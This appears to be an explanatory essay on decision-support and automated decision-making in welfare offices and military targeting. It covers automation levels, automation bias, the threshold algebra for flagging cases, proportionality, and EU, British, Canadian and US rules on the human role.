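# Decision Support and Automated Decisions in Government and War

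## The difference between supporting a decision and making one

A decision-support system is a computer system that gives a person facts, analysis or options to use in making a decision. In automated decision-making, a machine's output determines the outcome for someone without a real human decision. Governments and armed forces use both. Welfare agencies run software that looks for errors in claims, judges consult estimates of whether a defendant will offend again, and military staffs use software to sort surveillance data and propose targets. An official or officer may weigh the output, only confirm it, or learn of it after it has taken effect.

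### Where decision-support systems came from

The idea comes from business management. In 1960 Herbert Simon, who studied how organisations make decisions, sorted decisions by how far an organisation has a routine for them. Programmed decisions are repetitive and have a definite procedure, while nonprogrammed decisions are new, hard to define, or important enough to be treated individually. Simon meant these as the ends of a scale, with most decisions in between. He also divided deciding into three phases: intelligence, in the military sense of finding out that something calls for a decision; design, or working out possible courses of action; and choice.

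In *A Framework for Management Information Systems*, Gorry and Scott Morton (1971), two researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, applied Simon's ideas to computers. They renamed the two ends of the scale "structured" and "unstructured", and asked whether anyone could write down a rule for each phase. In a simple case of stock control, all three phases have rules. When stock falls below a set level, a formula gives the quantity to buy, and the order follows automatically. Their examples of unstructured decisions included buying another company. They wrote that where no phase has a rule, a computer can only give access to data and useful ways of displaying it. They expected interactive computing to help most with semi-structured decisions, where some phases have rules and others need a person's judgment.

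Scott Morton had already tried this out. He recalls in *Reflections of Decision Support Pioneers* that he did projects for Simon as a student. In 1966 he ran an experiment in which marketing and production managers planned the output of laundry equipment using a light pen and a screen connected to two large computers. In *A Brief History of Decision Support Systems*, Power treats this work as the field's turning point and identifies the first use of the term "decision support system" in the journal version of the 1971 framework.

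Gorry and Scott Morton expected the line between structured and unstructured decisions to move. Reordering stock had once been a well-paid middle manager's job, but by 1971 a formula did it better, on average, for standard items. They added that building decision support speeds up this shift, because designers must first model how the manager decides, and they can automate whatever part they can model. This did not trouble them, since ten more problems were waiting for every one solved. But stock control, as they pointed out, has an agreed goal and a clear test of success, and many decisions in a public office have neither.

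By 1980 the term "decision support system" was fashionable and loosely used. Ralph Sprague of the University of Hawaii, in a paper printed in Fick and Sprague's *Decision Support Systems*, reported that it was usually defined as an interactive computer system that helps decision makers use data and models to solve unstructured problems. Sprague found that few existing systems fully met this definition, while broader ones covered almost anything, so he described what such a system should do for its user. It should help in every phase of a decision, and it "does not impose a decision process on the user". Its use is also optional, so it has to be useful enough that people choose to use it.

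Sprague's example came from the police in Santa Clara County, California. A sergeant called up maps showing calls for service and response activity by zone, and tried different ways of dividing the area into beats. A later experiment applied linear programming, a mathematical method for finding the best allocation, to the same problem, and the result was less satisfactory than the sergeant's. This is one case, told by an advocate of such tools, but it shows what the founders had in mind. Averweg's *Historical Overview of Decision Support Systems (DSS)* gives the 1978 textbook definition by Peter Keen and Scott Morton, which reserves the term for settings where computers can help but "the manager's judgment is essential".

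In practice, the label "decision support" was applied more broadly. Power counts SAGE, the North American air-defence network completed in 1962, as probably the first decision-support system built around data, so military use is as old as commercial use. Power also describes a field study in which Steven Alter sorted 56 systems into seven types. These ranged from "file drawer" systems, which only retrieve records, to "suggestion models", which work out one specific decision for a fairly well-understood task, and the label has covered both ever since.

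### Four stages, each automated more or less

Automated decision-making does not require artificial intelligence. A fixed rule in an old program can refuse a claim as finally as a neural network can. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU institutions' use of personal data, makes this point in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) and lists eligibility for social benefits, medical diagnosis, recruitment and credit among the uses of automated decision-making. Legal definitions vary, and many depend on how much a human contributes to the decision.

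Most real systems automate only part of a decision, so asking whether the decision "is automated" rarely has a yes-or-no answer. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four stages that a designer can automate: gathering information, analysing it, selecting an option, and acting on it. Each stage can be anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic.

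A program that gathers information may fetch one file when a clerk asks for it, or search a dozen databases unprompted and show only the cases that look odd. Analysis may mean subtracting one figure from another, or producing a risk score, a number that expresses a model's predicted chance of an outcome such as reoffending or harm to a child. Acting ranges from printing a letter for signature to deducting money from next month's payment.

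For the selecting stage, the three researchers used a ten-step scale that Sheridan and William Verplank had drawn up in 1978 for remotely operated undersea vehicles. On the first step, the computer gives no help. On the second it offers a full set of options, on the third a short list, and on the fourth a single suggestion. On the fifth it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and on the sixth it does so unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. The seventh, eighth and ninth steps differ in whether the computer tells the person anything afterwards. On the tenth, it decides everything and ignores the person.

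The model describes designs better than it predicts how operators behave. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study operators of complex industrial systems, agree with a critic that models of this type may not describe what those operators do. At the same setting on the scale, operators can be careful in one control room and inattentive in another. Part of the reason, as Parasuraman and colleagues noted, is that automation changes people's work as well as taking some of it away.

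### One benefits office, five versions

Suppose a housing benefit office checks for overpayments. A claimant reported earnings of 900 for March, and the tax record shows 1,400. If the tax record is right, the office has paid her too much. But her employer may have paid February's wages late, or entered her travel expenses as pay. The computer may also have matched her with someone else of the same name.

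In version one, the system displays the two records side by side. A clerk considers what could explain the gap between them, calls the employer, and decides whether there was an overpayment and what to do about it. The machine has done little more than gather information, but somebody chose which databases it searches and how large a gap must be before it appears on the screen.

In version two, the system lists possible explanations with the evidence for each. This can improve the clerk's work, because a tired person may forget to consider late wages. But the clerk may never think of an explanation that is missing from the list. The clerk still has to choose, and cannot close the file without forming some view of what happened.

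Version three lists the claimant as owing 180 and recommends that the clerk approve recovery of the debt. A recommendation here means one preferred answer, whereas evidence or a set of options leaves the answer open. Because a proposed outcome now exists before the clerk opens the file, the clerk's job changes from finding out what happened to finding a reason to disagree. The EDPS observes that such an output comes at the end of a chain of automated steps, in which the system has already selected the data that matter and drawn inferences from them. A clerk who sees only the final output has little to check.

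Version three required a person to act before a debt was imposed. Version four issues the debt after ten days unless a clerk objects, so the same letter goes out whether the clerk studied the file and agreed or was on holiday.

Version five issues the debt. The claimant may first reach a human being when she appeals.

| Version | Gathering | Analysing | Selecting | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Displays records | Machine | Clerk | Clerk | Clerk |
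| 2. Lists explanations | Machine | Machine and clerk | Clerk | Clerk |
| 3. Recommends recovery | Machine | Machine | Machine proposes, clerk approves | Clerk |
| 4. Issues debt unless clerk objects | Machine | Machine | Machine, with a clerk's veto | Machine |
| 5. Issues debt | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine |

The clerk formally makes the decision until version four removes the need for approval, but may lose the most control one step earlier, when version three replaces a list of explanations with a recommendation. How much control the clerk keeps depends largely on working conditions. A clerk who must clear 200 recommendations in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has a little over two minutes for each, which is too short to ring an employer, so the office is in effect running version five with a signature added. If the same clerk has twenty files, the payslips and a manager who tolerates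 refusals, version three may still leave the decision to the clerk.

The EDPS borrows the term "quasi-automation" from the researcher Ben Wagner for decisions that people formally make under the influence of a system's recommendations. It proposes that an organisation whose staff rely heavily on such recommendations should presume that the process is automated and apply the corresponding safeguards. This sensibly puts the burden on the organisation, because claimants don't know the caseloads.

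The recommendation also combines two questions. Whether the claimant was overpaid is a question of fact. Whether to recover the money, and how fast, from someone who is behind on her rent is a judgment-laden decision, one that facts alone do not settle because it requires weighing values or interpreting an open standard such as "undue hardship". Officials can answer it differently because they have discretion, the room that law or orders leave them to choose between outcomes. Commanders have it too. The law of war's rule of proportionality forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the military advantage, and no measurement can settle what counts as excessive. When a system prints "recover 180", its output includes a judgment about hardship as well as a sum, perhaps without anyone having intended that.

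### Words for what the person does

With a human in the loop, a person must approve each decision before it takes effect, as the clerk does when the system recommends recovery. With a human on the loop, the machine acts while a person watches and can intervene, as when the system issues the debt unless the clerk objects. Both terms describe the arrangement, not how much thought the person gives to a case.

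An override is a human decision that departs from what the system recommended. People can override too rarely or too often. Automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. Following a system that is nearly always right is reasonable, but the clerk shows automation bias when he or she approves the debt even though a payslip in the file shows that the wages were late. Experiments can measure how often this happens, and the rates vary with the task.

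Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, is the tendency to reject a machine's output even when it would be better to follow it. *Human supervision and decision-support systems* (Barot, 2024), a review for the French data-protection authority, describes a 2015 study of it by Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues. Participants who had watched an algorithm make forecasts, including some mistakes, tended to choose a human forecaster over it, even though the human's errors were up to twice as large. So an office cannot correct automation bias simply by telling its clerks to be suspicious, because they may start to reject good recommendations along with the bad.

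Rubber-stamping means approving outputs without examining them, so that the human step changes nothing. It can result from automation bias, but it can also happen without any error of judgment. A clerk may suspect that many of the debts are wrong and sign them anyway, because there is no time to check or because the manager counts refusals against the staff. Rubber-stamping is hard to detect from outside, because a 98 per cent approval rate could mean that the system is very good or that the clerks are not reading its recommendations. To tell which, an auditor would have to find cases where the system was wrong and see how many the clerks caught.

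### What makes a setting high-stakes

Much delegation to machines is harmless. Barot mentions software that picks the quickest route to work or suggests a song. A bad suggestion wastes a few minutes, and the person affected can switch the software off.

Public decisions can differ from this in three ways that compound one another. First, the state can use coercive power to take money, remove a child, detain a person or, in war, kill. Second, the harm may be severe or impossible to reverse. A refund two years later does not give a family back the flat it lost, and nothing compensates someone killed by mistake. Third, the people affected often cannot opt out. An applicant turned down by one bank can try another, but a welfare claimant has no other office to apply to, and nobody in a war zone has agreed to the other side's use of targeting software. They may not know that a machine played a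 part, as the EDPS warns, which makes a mistake harder to contest.

Sprague's manager could drop a tool that gave poor advice, and the manager's own firm bore much of the loss from using it badly. In a benefits office, the clerk uses the system but the claimant suffers from its errors. A faulty rule can also harm more people than a careless clerk can, because it applies to everyone who fits it and not just to one caseload. If the office runs 500,000 checks a year and the rule wrongly produces a debt in one per cent of them, 5,000 people receive a demand for money they do not owe.

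## Arguments over whether facts can be separated from judgment

In the benefits office, the output "recover 180" combined a question of fact with a question of judgment. An obvious remedy is to have machines establish what happened and people decide what to do about it, but people have long disputed whether the two can be separated cleanly. Critics of automation argue that programmers make judgments long before the final decision, when they write the rules and definitions. Their opponents reply that human judgment is overrated, and that on many questions a simple formula does better than an expert.

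### Calculation and judgment

The best-known case for reserving some decisions for people is *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), by Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning what people typed into questions, and he was disturbed by how readily they confided in it. According to the Social Science Research Council's page on the book, its central distinction is between deciding and choosing. Deciding is computation, which someone can ultimately program, while choosing takes judgment, which can draw on non-mathematical factors such as emotion.

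Weizenbaum's objection to computers making such decisions was moral. In a passage quoted in *The Limits of Computation* (Berry, 2023), he allowed that they can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, and may sometimes be correct, but only "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". *Judging Computation* (Berry, 2024) quotes more of the passage, which concludes that "since we do not now have any ways of making computers wise", nobody should give them tasks that demand wisdom. Test scores cannot refute this moral argument, but it is hard to apply because the passage offers no way of telling which tasks demand wisdom.

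One of his supporting reasons is weak. He wrote that "judgment" is the wrong word for a computer's decision because logic allows it only one outcome, but most people would want a benefits office to reach the same outcome whenever the facts are the same. A worry he had raised in 1972 has held up better. He wrote that if no human being is responsible for what a machine prints out, a person who objects has no basis for challenging it.

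### Rules rewritten as code

In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the legal scholar Danielle Citron describes a more practical problem in American welfare offices. Under administrative law, agencies are generally expected to publish proposed rules and take comments, and they owe a person notice and a hearing when they decide that person's case. Software can bypass both procedures. Programmers change rules when they translate them into code, without any public debate, and the program then applies the altered rule to each claimant, often without a usable record of the reasons.

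Her main example is the Colorado Benefits Management System. Its code denied Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to pregnant women because they were "not in an approved facility". For about two years, it also held women with breast or cervical cancer to income limits that federal law did not allow. The system made as many as 11,000 errors a month. Staff learned to enter fictitious data to get the right result, and officials published 5,943 pages of such workarounds. Eligibility workers reviewed and finalised the computer's decisions throughout, but this did not solve the problem.

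Most of these were plain mistakes, however. *The Automated Administrative State* (2020), a follow-up to Citron's article, likewise attributes the wrong rules in benefits software mostly to error or inattention. Better testing would catch many of them. Citron recommends that independent experts write hypothetical cases with known answers and run them through the system before launch. Colorado is therefore stronger evidence against untested software than against coding rules.

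The Colorado system asked people applying for food stamps whether they were beggars. Debugging can't settle whether that question belongs on the form, because a programmer or an official decided that begging was relevant. Citron argues that a choice like this goes beyond interpreting a rule and arguably makes a new one, which the public should have had the chance to debate. Citron also recommends against automating policies that leave room for discretion. Signs of discretion include a statute under which an official "may" do something and a rule that lets people plead circumstances no programmer could foresee.

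The Dutch student grants office is a good example of what happens when a government automates such a policy anyway, because it went from almost complete discretion to almost none. In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, Bovens and Zouridis (2002) describe officials who knew most of their applicants and sometimes telephoned to ask how they were getting on. The political scientist Michael Lipsky called such officials "street-level bureaucrats", meaning public employees who deal directly with citizens and have real freedom in how they treat them.

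Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print letters. But automating one step meant standardising the steps before it, and the rules tightened as computers took over more of the work. By the early 1980s, officials did little more than press a button to accept the computer's proposal. A 1986 law then set out the assessment in such detail that clerks only typed in the forms and the computer decided. A person assessed the application only if the student lodged an objection.

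Dutch speeding fines changed in the same way in 1990, when cameras and a central computer replaced police officers and prosecutors. A prosecutor could once reduce the fine of a driver who proved that a traffic sign had been missing, but the new law did not permit this.

Bovens and Zouridis argue that discretion had moved to system designers, legal policy staff and IT experts, who still had to decide what vague terms meant and which definitions to use. When the grants office takes its income figures from the tax authority, there is pressure to make both use the same definition of income, which can change who gets a grant. An administrative court later rejected the way the designers had coded the rules on students' travel expenses. Bovens and Zouridis ask who checks the designers, because courts are used to reviewing what an official did in one case and the designers' work was closer to drafting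 the law.

Their evidence comes from two large agencies that processed huge numbers of similar cases under if-then rules, and they leave open whether teaching, nursing or policing would change in the same way. For agencies like these, though, they make it hard to see the software as a neutral tool for applying the law, because it contains someone's interpretation of that law.

### The case for formulas

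The old officials, however, sometimes decided on bad grounds. In the same grants office, someone decided that a girl should get less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. A head of department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone who could afford a car could pay for an education. If Weizenbaum's complaint is that machines decide on grounds nobody should accept, it applies to people too. Bovens and Zouridis note that an expert system "will not look out the window", and they cite research in comparable agencies which found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when such systems fully supported them.

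Psychology supplies broader evidence. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared trained clinicians with simple statistical rules at predicting outcomes such as academic success or whether a prisoner would break parole. The rules matched or beat the clinicians in nearly all of them. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 such studies of health and human behaviour. The rules did clearly better in a little under half, the clinicians did better in only eight, and the rest were roughly ties.

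Inconsistency is a large part of why formulas outperform clinicians. A clinician may consider a patient's work history one day and forget it another, while a formula gives it the same weight every time. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg built formulas from clinicians' own past judgments. The formulas applied the clinicians' knowledge consistently, and he found that they were usually more accurate than the clinicians themselves.

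Meehl also described when people should overrule a formula. Suppose it predicts, from years of regular habits, that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but the professor has just broken a leg. The benefits clerk with a payslip that shows late wages has the same kind of reason to overrule the formula. Meehl and others later warned that experts who are free to depart from a formula tend to make too many exceptions.

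Citron considers the objection that keeping discretion merely replaces a programmer's distortions with an official's prejudice. Citron concedes that coding errors tend to help some people and hurt others, while a prejudiced official repeatedly harms the same group. Citron nevertheless argues that software can constrain officials without deciding for them, by listing the factors to consider and requiring officials to enter their reasons and the weight they gave each factor. Experiments would be needed to show whether such tools work.

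Formulas can also be biased. Gilman (2026), in *Code and Consequences*, argues that historical biases against the poor feed into the fraud-detection systems now common in public benefits. A formula fitted to old investigations will partly predict whom investigators used to suspect, and will do so very consistently.

Meehl's evidence is also limited because the studies compared predictions with something that later happened, such as a prisoner breaking parole, or with a diagnosis that someone could check. Better predictions give a parole board a more accurate estimate of the risk, but the board still has to decide whether a risk of, say, 30 per cent is too high. No later event will show that it drew the line in the right place, because that depends on how bad it is to hold someone who would have stayed out of trouble, compared with releasing someone who goes on to hurt somebody.

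### The value judgment inside a flag

A little algebra shows where value judgments enter the decision. Suppose a system estimates the probability, *p*, that the office overpaid a claimant, and the office must either send a demand or leave the claimant alone. Sending a demand to someone who owes nothing does harm, C_false, and failing to pursue a real debt causes a loss, C_miss. Assume for now that correct decisions cause neither.

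Sending the demand then has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_false, because 1 − *p* is the chance that the claimant owes nothing. Doing nothing has an expected cost of *p* × C_miss. The office should act when acting is cheaper:

(1 − *p*) × C_false < *p* × C_miss

Adding *p* × C_false to both sides gives C_false < *p* × (C_false + C_miss). So the office should act when

*p* > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

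If a false accusation is nine times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 0.9. If the two are equally bad, it is 0.5. Only the ratio of the two harms matters, and it cannot be determined from data about claimants. Gilman lists bankruptcy, job loss and psychological trauma among the consequences for thousands of people whom such systems wrongly accused. Even with this evidence, somebody has to judge how many missed overpayments are as bad as one such case. The two harms also fall mostly on different parties, the treasury for a miss and the claimant for a false accusation.

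A system that only flags cases for attention, without recommending an action, still relies on a value judgment. It flags a case when the estimated probability *p* exceeds a threshold, and whoever set that threshold decided, knowingly or not, how bad a false flag is compared with a missed case. A designer who flags every case above 0.5 because that is the software's default has treated the two errors as equally bad.

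The right threshold for flagging also depends on what a flag leads to. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) gives the example of a security system that wrongly flags an unarmed person as a threat. A human checks the video, sees no weapon, and takes no further action. When a false flag does so little harm, it makes sense to set a low threshold. If a miss is nine times as bad as an unnecessary check, the system should flag anyone whose probability of being a threat is above 0.1. The same flag becomes dangerous if it triggers a weapon. In a benefits office, flags meant only to prompt a telephone call become dangerous if short-staffed managers start sending demands based on them.

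When a system looks for something rare, its flags are wrong more often than most people expect. If an office has overpaid 1 per cent of 100,000 claimants, a system that catches 90 per cent of the overpayments and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else will flag 900 people correctly and 4,950 wrongly.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overpaid | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Not overpaid | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
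| Total | 5,850 | 94,150 | 100,000 |

Of the 5,850 flags, 900 are right, or about 15 per cent. A vendor could truthfully advertise this system as 95 per cent accurate, since it classifies 94,950 people correctly, but a system that never flagged anybody would be 99 per cent accurate. Most of the flags are wrong because people who owe nothing far outnumber overpaid claimants, so even a low error rate produces more false flags than there are overpaid claimants to find.

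If all a clerk knows about a claimant is that the system flagged her, the chance that the office overpaid her is about 0.15, far below the threshold of 0.9 and well below 0.5. An office that sends a demand to everyone on the list accepts 4,950 false accusations to catch 900 debts, so it acts as if missing one overpayment were at least five and a half times as bad as falsely accusing one person. Few officials would defend that ratio in public. To reach 0.9 while still catching 900 overpayments, the system could wrongly flag no more than 100 people, which is about one in a thousand of those who owe nothing instead of one in twenty.

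The formula has a gap, and it is the one that matters most to the claimant who is behind on her rent. It assumed that acting on a real debt does no harm. Call the hardship that recovery would cause her H, and add it to the expected cost of acting. The office should now act only when

*p* × (C_miss − H) > (1 − *p*) × C_false

If H is as large as C_miss, the left side is never above zero, so the office should never act, even when *p* is 1 and the debt is certain. The office would therefore still have to make a judgment even if it knew the facts perfectly.

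A defender of automation can accept every step of this argument and propose writing the values down. A legislature could declare that a false accusation is nine times as bad as a miss, and the machine would apply that ratio to everyone. A published ratio is easier to challenge than an official's mood, and it would have protected the girl who could sew. But the proposal sets C_false at one figure for everyone, although a false demand would hurt some people much more than others. H is even harder to fix in advance, because hardship comes in forms that nobody listed. The proposal therefore works best in routine cases and worst in the cases for which legislatures wrote terms like "undue hardship".

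Wood and Rebera go further and argue that good judgment cannot be codified at all, because it consists in seeing what a particular situation calls for. If it could be codified, they reason, someone could put it into the machine, and probably would. That inference is too quick, since stock control also took a manager's judgment until somebody found the formula. Their argument is stronger on the difference between what an army may do and what it should do. A targeting system might correctly identify an enemy soldier as a lawful target but miss the reason not to attack him. In the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell held his fire on an enemy soldier who was running along a trench holding up his trousers. The man was a lawful target, and a list of target features would not have included the detail that stopped Orwell from shooting.

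### Weighing civilian lives against military advantage

A judgment of this kind is central to targeting under the law of war, because proportionality depends on how much civilian harm is excessive. The cost formula needs civilian harm and military advantage in the same unit, but the law gives no rate of exchange between dead and injured civilians and, say, a destroyed bridge. Lawyers generally test the commander's decision against what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available at the time. That test rules out some answers but leaves a range within which reasonable commanders may disagree.

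It therefore matters a great deal whether a system recommends an attack decision or supplies information for one. A system that labels a strike "proportionate" must have some rate for weighing civilian harm against military advantage. A programmer may have set that rate, or the system may have learned it from past strikes, in which case it reproduces what earlier commanders approved, including anything they should not have approved. Some lawyers have suggested that armed forces could set conservative limits on expected civilian harm in advance and leave a machine to apply them. This keeps a human judgment in the process, but someone makes it before knowing the circumstances of the attack, on which proportionality mostly depends.

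Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, argues that even a system that only supplies information, such as estimates of how many people are in a building or how far a blast will reach, can displace the judgment it is supposed to inform. The main example is the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, which the United States and some of its allies have used. This is the number of expected civilian deaths below which a commander may be able to approve a strike without going to a higher authority. It was never a legal test of proportionality, but Dorsey argues that a fixed benchmark turns an open question into a comparison of two figures, which a commander can approve without much thought.

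The psychological mechanism is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one sees. If software estimates four deaths, a commander may adjust from four even when fresh reports suggest a very different number. In *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting?* (2026), Dorsey traces the habit of quantifying war back to Vietnam, where the American military scored the "pacification" of villages using measures such as enemy presence, based on reports that were often subjective and sometimes manipulated. Weizenbaum quoted Hannah Arendt's remark that the policymakers of that period "did not judge; they calculated". On this account, AI continues an old practice faster and on a larger scale. This is an argument about risk, and only a comparison of strikes planned with and without such tools could show how often the risk comes true.

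The opposing view is that commanders who know more kill fewer civilians by mistake. Dorsey accepts that these tools can improve awareness of a situation and in some cases help to protect civilians, citing a 2022 study by Larry Lewis and Andrew Ilachinski of the Center for Naval Analyses, an American research organisation. Proportionality concerns expected harm, and a commander who doesn't know that three families are sheltering in a basement won't expect to harm them. The law also requires feasible precautions to avoid or reduce harm before any weighing begins, and good information helps commanders take them. If surveillance shows that a market empties at dusk, the attack can wait until then, which may leave very little expected harm to weigh.

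A casualty cut-off can limit strikes as well as permit them. American forces sometimes set it at zero, so that any strike expected to kill even one civilian had to go to a more senior officer. That rule probably protects civilians more dependably than asking each commander to reflect. American forces have also reportedly used a cut-off of thirty, but the objection to that is mainly that thirty is too high, not that a number was used.

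The case against systems that recommend actions is stronger than the case against systems that only provide information. The latter case depends on what the information leaves out. Models that estimate collateral damage, for example, often omit secondary explosions and the longer-term effects of destroying infrastructure. An estimate of three deaths looks complete, so the commander needs to know that it does not count the people who will fall ill when the pumping station next door stops working.

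## Laws and policies on the human role

Few legislators have tried to distinguish facts from judgment. Most laws on automated decisions depend instead on how much a person contributed to the outcome. Some apply only when nobody took a real part in the decision, while others apply whenever a system influenced it. Once the clerk approves "recover 180", the first kind of law may no longer apply, but the second still does.

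### Decisions "based solely" on automated processing

The best-known rule is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may fully automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the decision. A law that authorises full automation must include suitable safeguards.

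Benefits offices mostly depend on legislation to authorise automated decisions, because claimants do not sign contracts and can hardly refuse consent if they need the money. Claimants' protection therefore varies by country. Since 2017, Germany's general law on administrative procedure has allowed fully automated decisions only where legislation permits them and an official would have no discretion and no latitude in assessing the case. This is close to the limit Danielle Citron proposed for American agencies. Germany's test for social benefits is looser. The office may fully automate a decision unless something about the case gives a reason for an official to handle it, and it must consider relevant facts from the claimant that the automatic process would miss.

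Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an office could try to avoid it by employing someone to sign everything. European data-protection regulators addressed this in 2018 guidance, which says that a token gesture does not count as human involvement and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org, describes how four Uber drivers challenged the closure of their accounts after the company's systems flagged suspected fraud. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view to the regulators, finding that the human part in such decisions was little more than symbolic. Rubber-stamping therefore does not take a decision outside Article 22, but the person affected has to discover and prove that it happened.

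In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU went further, in case C-634/21. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a lender a score predicting whether a loan applicant would repay, and the lender refused the loan. The applicant wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method only in outline and argued that its customers made the decisions. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to a refusal.

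The Court was concerned about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA could decline to explain the score because it had not made a decision, and the lender could not explain the score because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. Treating the score as the decision makes SCHUFA responsible for explaining it.

This weakens the defence that a human made the final decision, but how widely it applies is uncertain, because the Court did not quantify "strongly" and the case concerned a private loan. The reasoning seems to apply to a welfare agency that buys fraud scores from a contractor, since its clerks could explain a score no better than the lender could. It applies less clearly where one office both calculates the score and acts on it, because that office can be required to explain the whole process anyway.

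Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that would recast the right as a list of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions. National governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, resisted. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (March 2026), European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil-liberties groups, welcomed the apparent removal of this change from the Council's first draft.

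According to the Council of the EU's *Explanatory Note* (2026), the April draft kept the prohibition and its limited exceptions but clarified that, under the exception for contracts, a company could automate a decision even if a human could have made it. The May draft, in the Council's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), added that a company with several equally effective automated methods should use the least intrusive one. These changes would matter more to lenders and insurers than to benefits offices.

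The Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that it had agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Negotiations can begin once the European Parliament adopts its own position, according to *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), a late-November summary by the law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin. Meanwhile, the existing Article 22 stays in force.

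### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates systems according to their use. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses, which include deciding whether to grant, reduce or reclaim essential public benefits, along with many uses in policing, migration and the courts. A system stays on the list even if a clerk signs off on its decisions. But the Act covers only AI, and its definition excludes programs that merely execute rules written by people. Software like Colorado's benefits system, which had wrongly coded rules, would probably not be covered, though Article 22 of the GDPR could still apply to its decisions.

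Under Article 14, the provider of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, especially where the system gives information or recommendations to a human decision-maker. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

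The Act is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance by their faces or other biometric features. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although legislation can waive this for police, border and asylum authorities where the requirement would be disproportionate.

For most systems, Article 14 covers what people are able to do but sets no minimum for what they actually do. It does not require a clerk to spend a set amount of time on a case or catch a set share of errors. An office could buy a system that meets every design requirement and then give each clerk 200 recommendations a day to review. The duty to provide "support" is critics' best basis for arguing that such a caseload is unlawful, but no court has ruled on this because these duties do not apply yet.

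Article 6(3) comes closer than any other part of the EU AI Act to separating decision support from decision-making. It exempts a listed system from the high-risk category if the system poses no significant risk, including by not materially influencing decisions. A system can qualify if it does a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, detects departures from earlier decision patterns without replacing a human assessment, or does a preparatory task for an assessment. The provider judges whether its own product qualifies and must document its reasons.

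The exemption never covers a system that profiles people by using personal data to evaluate things like their finances, health or behaviour. In the benefits office, software that only displays two income records side by side might qualify, but software that estimates each claimant's chance of having been overpaid would not, even if it only ranked cases for a clerk to examine. This seems the right place to draw the line, because even flagging a case depends on a value judgment.

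Legislators have since delayed the high-risk duties. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that Regulation 2026/1744 entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to the law firm Orrick's guide, *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the regulation moved the start of the Annex III duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt unless someone substantially modifies them. But those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, so a welfare office with an older tool may have until then.

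### Britain, Canada and the United States

Britain inherited Article 22 when it left the EU and has since replaced it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose new rules took effect in February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers can define meaningful involvement more precisely by regulation.

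The Act puts into statute what EU regulators had put into guidance, but it permits most automated decisions that Article 22 would have restricted. The organisation must inform the person, accept representations, provide human intervention and allow a challenge. For most decisions, British law guarantees human intervention only after the decision and only to people who ask for it. A general restriction remains only where the decision relies on sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

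Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, last revised in June 2025, covers federal departments' use of technology that assists or replaces human judgment in administrative decisions about clients or in related assessments. A department completes a questionnaire that places the system at one of four impact levels, based on its likely effects on such things as rights, health and economic interests. The system may decide without direct human involvement at the two lower levels, but at the two higher levels people must take part at defined points and a human must make the final decision. Departments must also explain decisions and tell clients how to challenge them.

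The Canadian approach usefully ties the human role to the stakes. A department can automate a routine address check and keep officials for decisions that could ruin someone. But the human who makes "the final decision" may still be a clerk with two minutes for each file. The system's impact level also comes from a questionnaire that the department completes about its own system.

In the United States, the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21 for federal agencies in April 2025. It focuses on "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on people's rights, safety or access to government services. Such a system counts as high-impact even if a human oversees it. Agencies must test these systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them and train the people who operate them. They must also ensure suitable human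 oversight and, where appropriate, give affected people timely human review and a chance to appeal.

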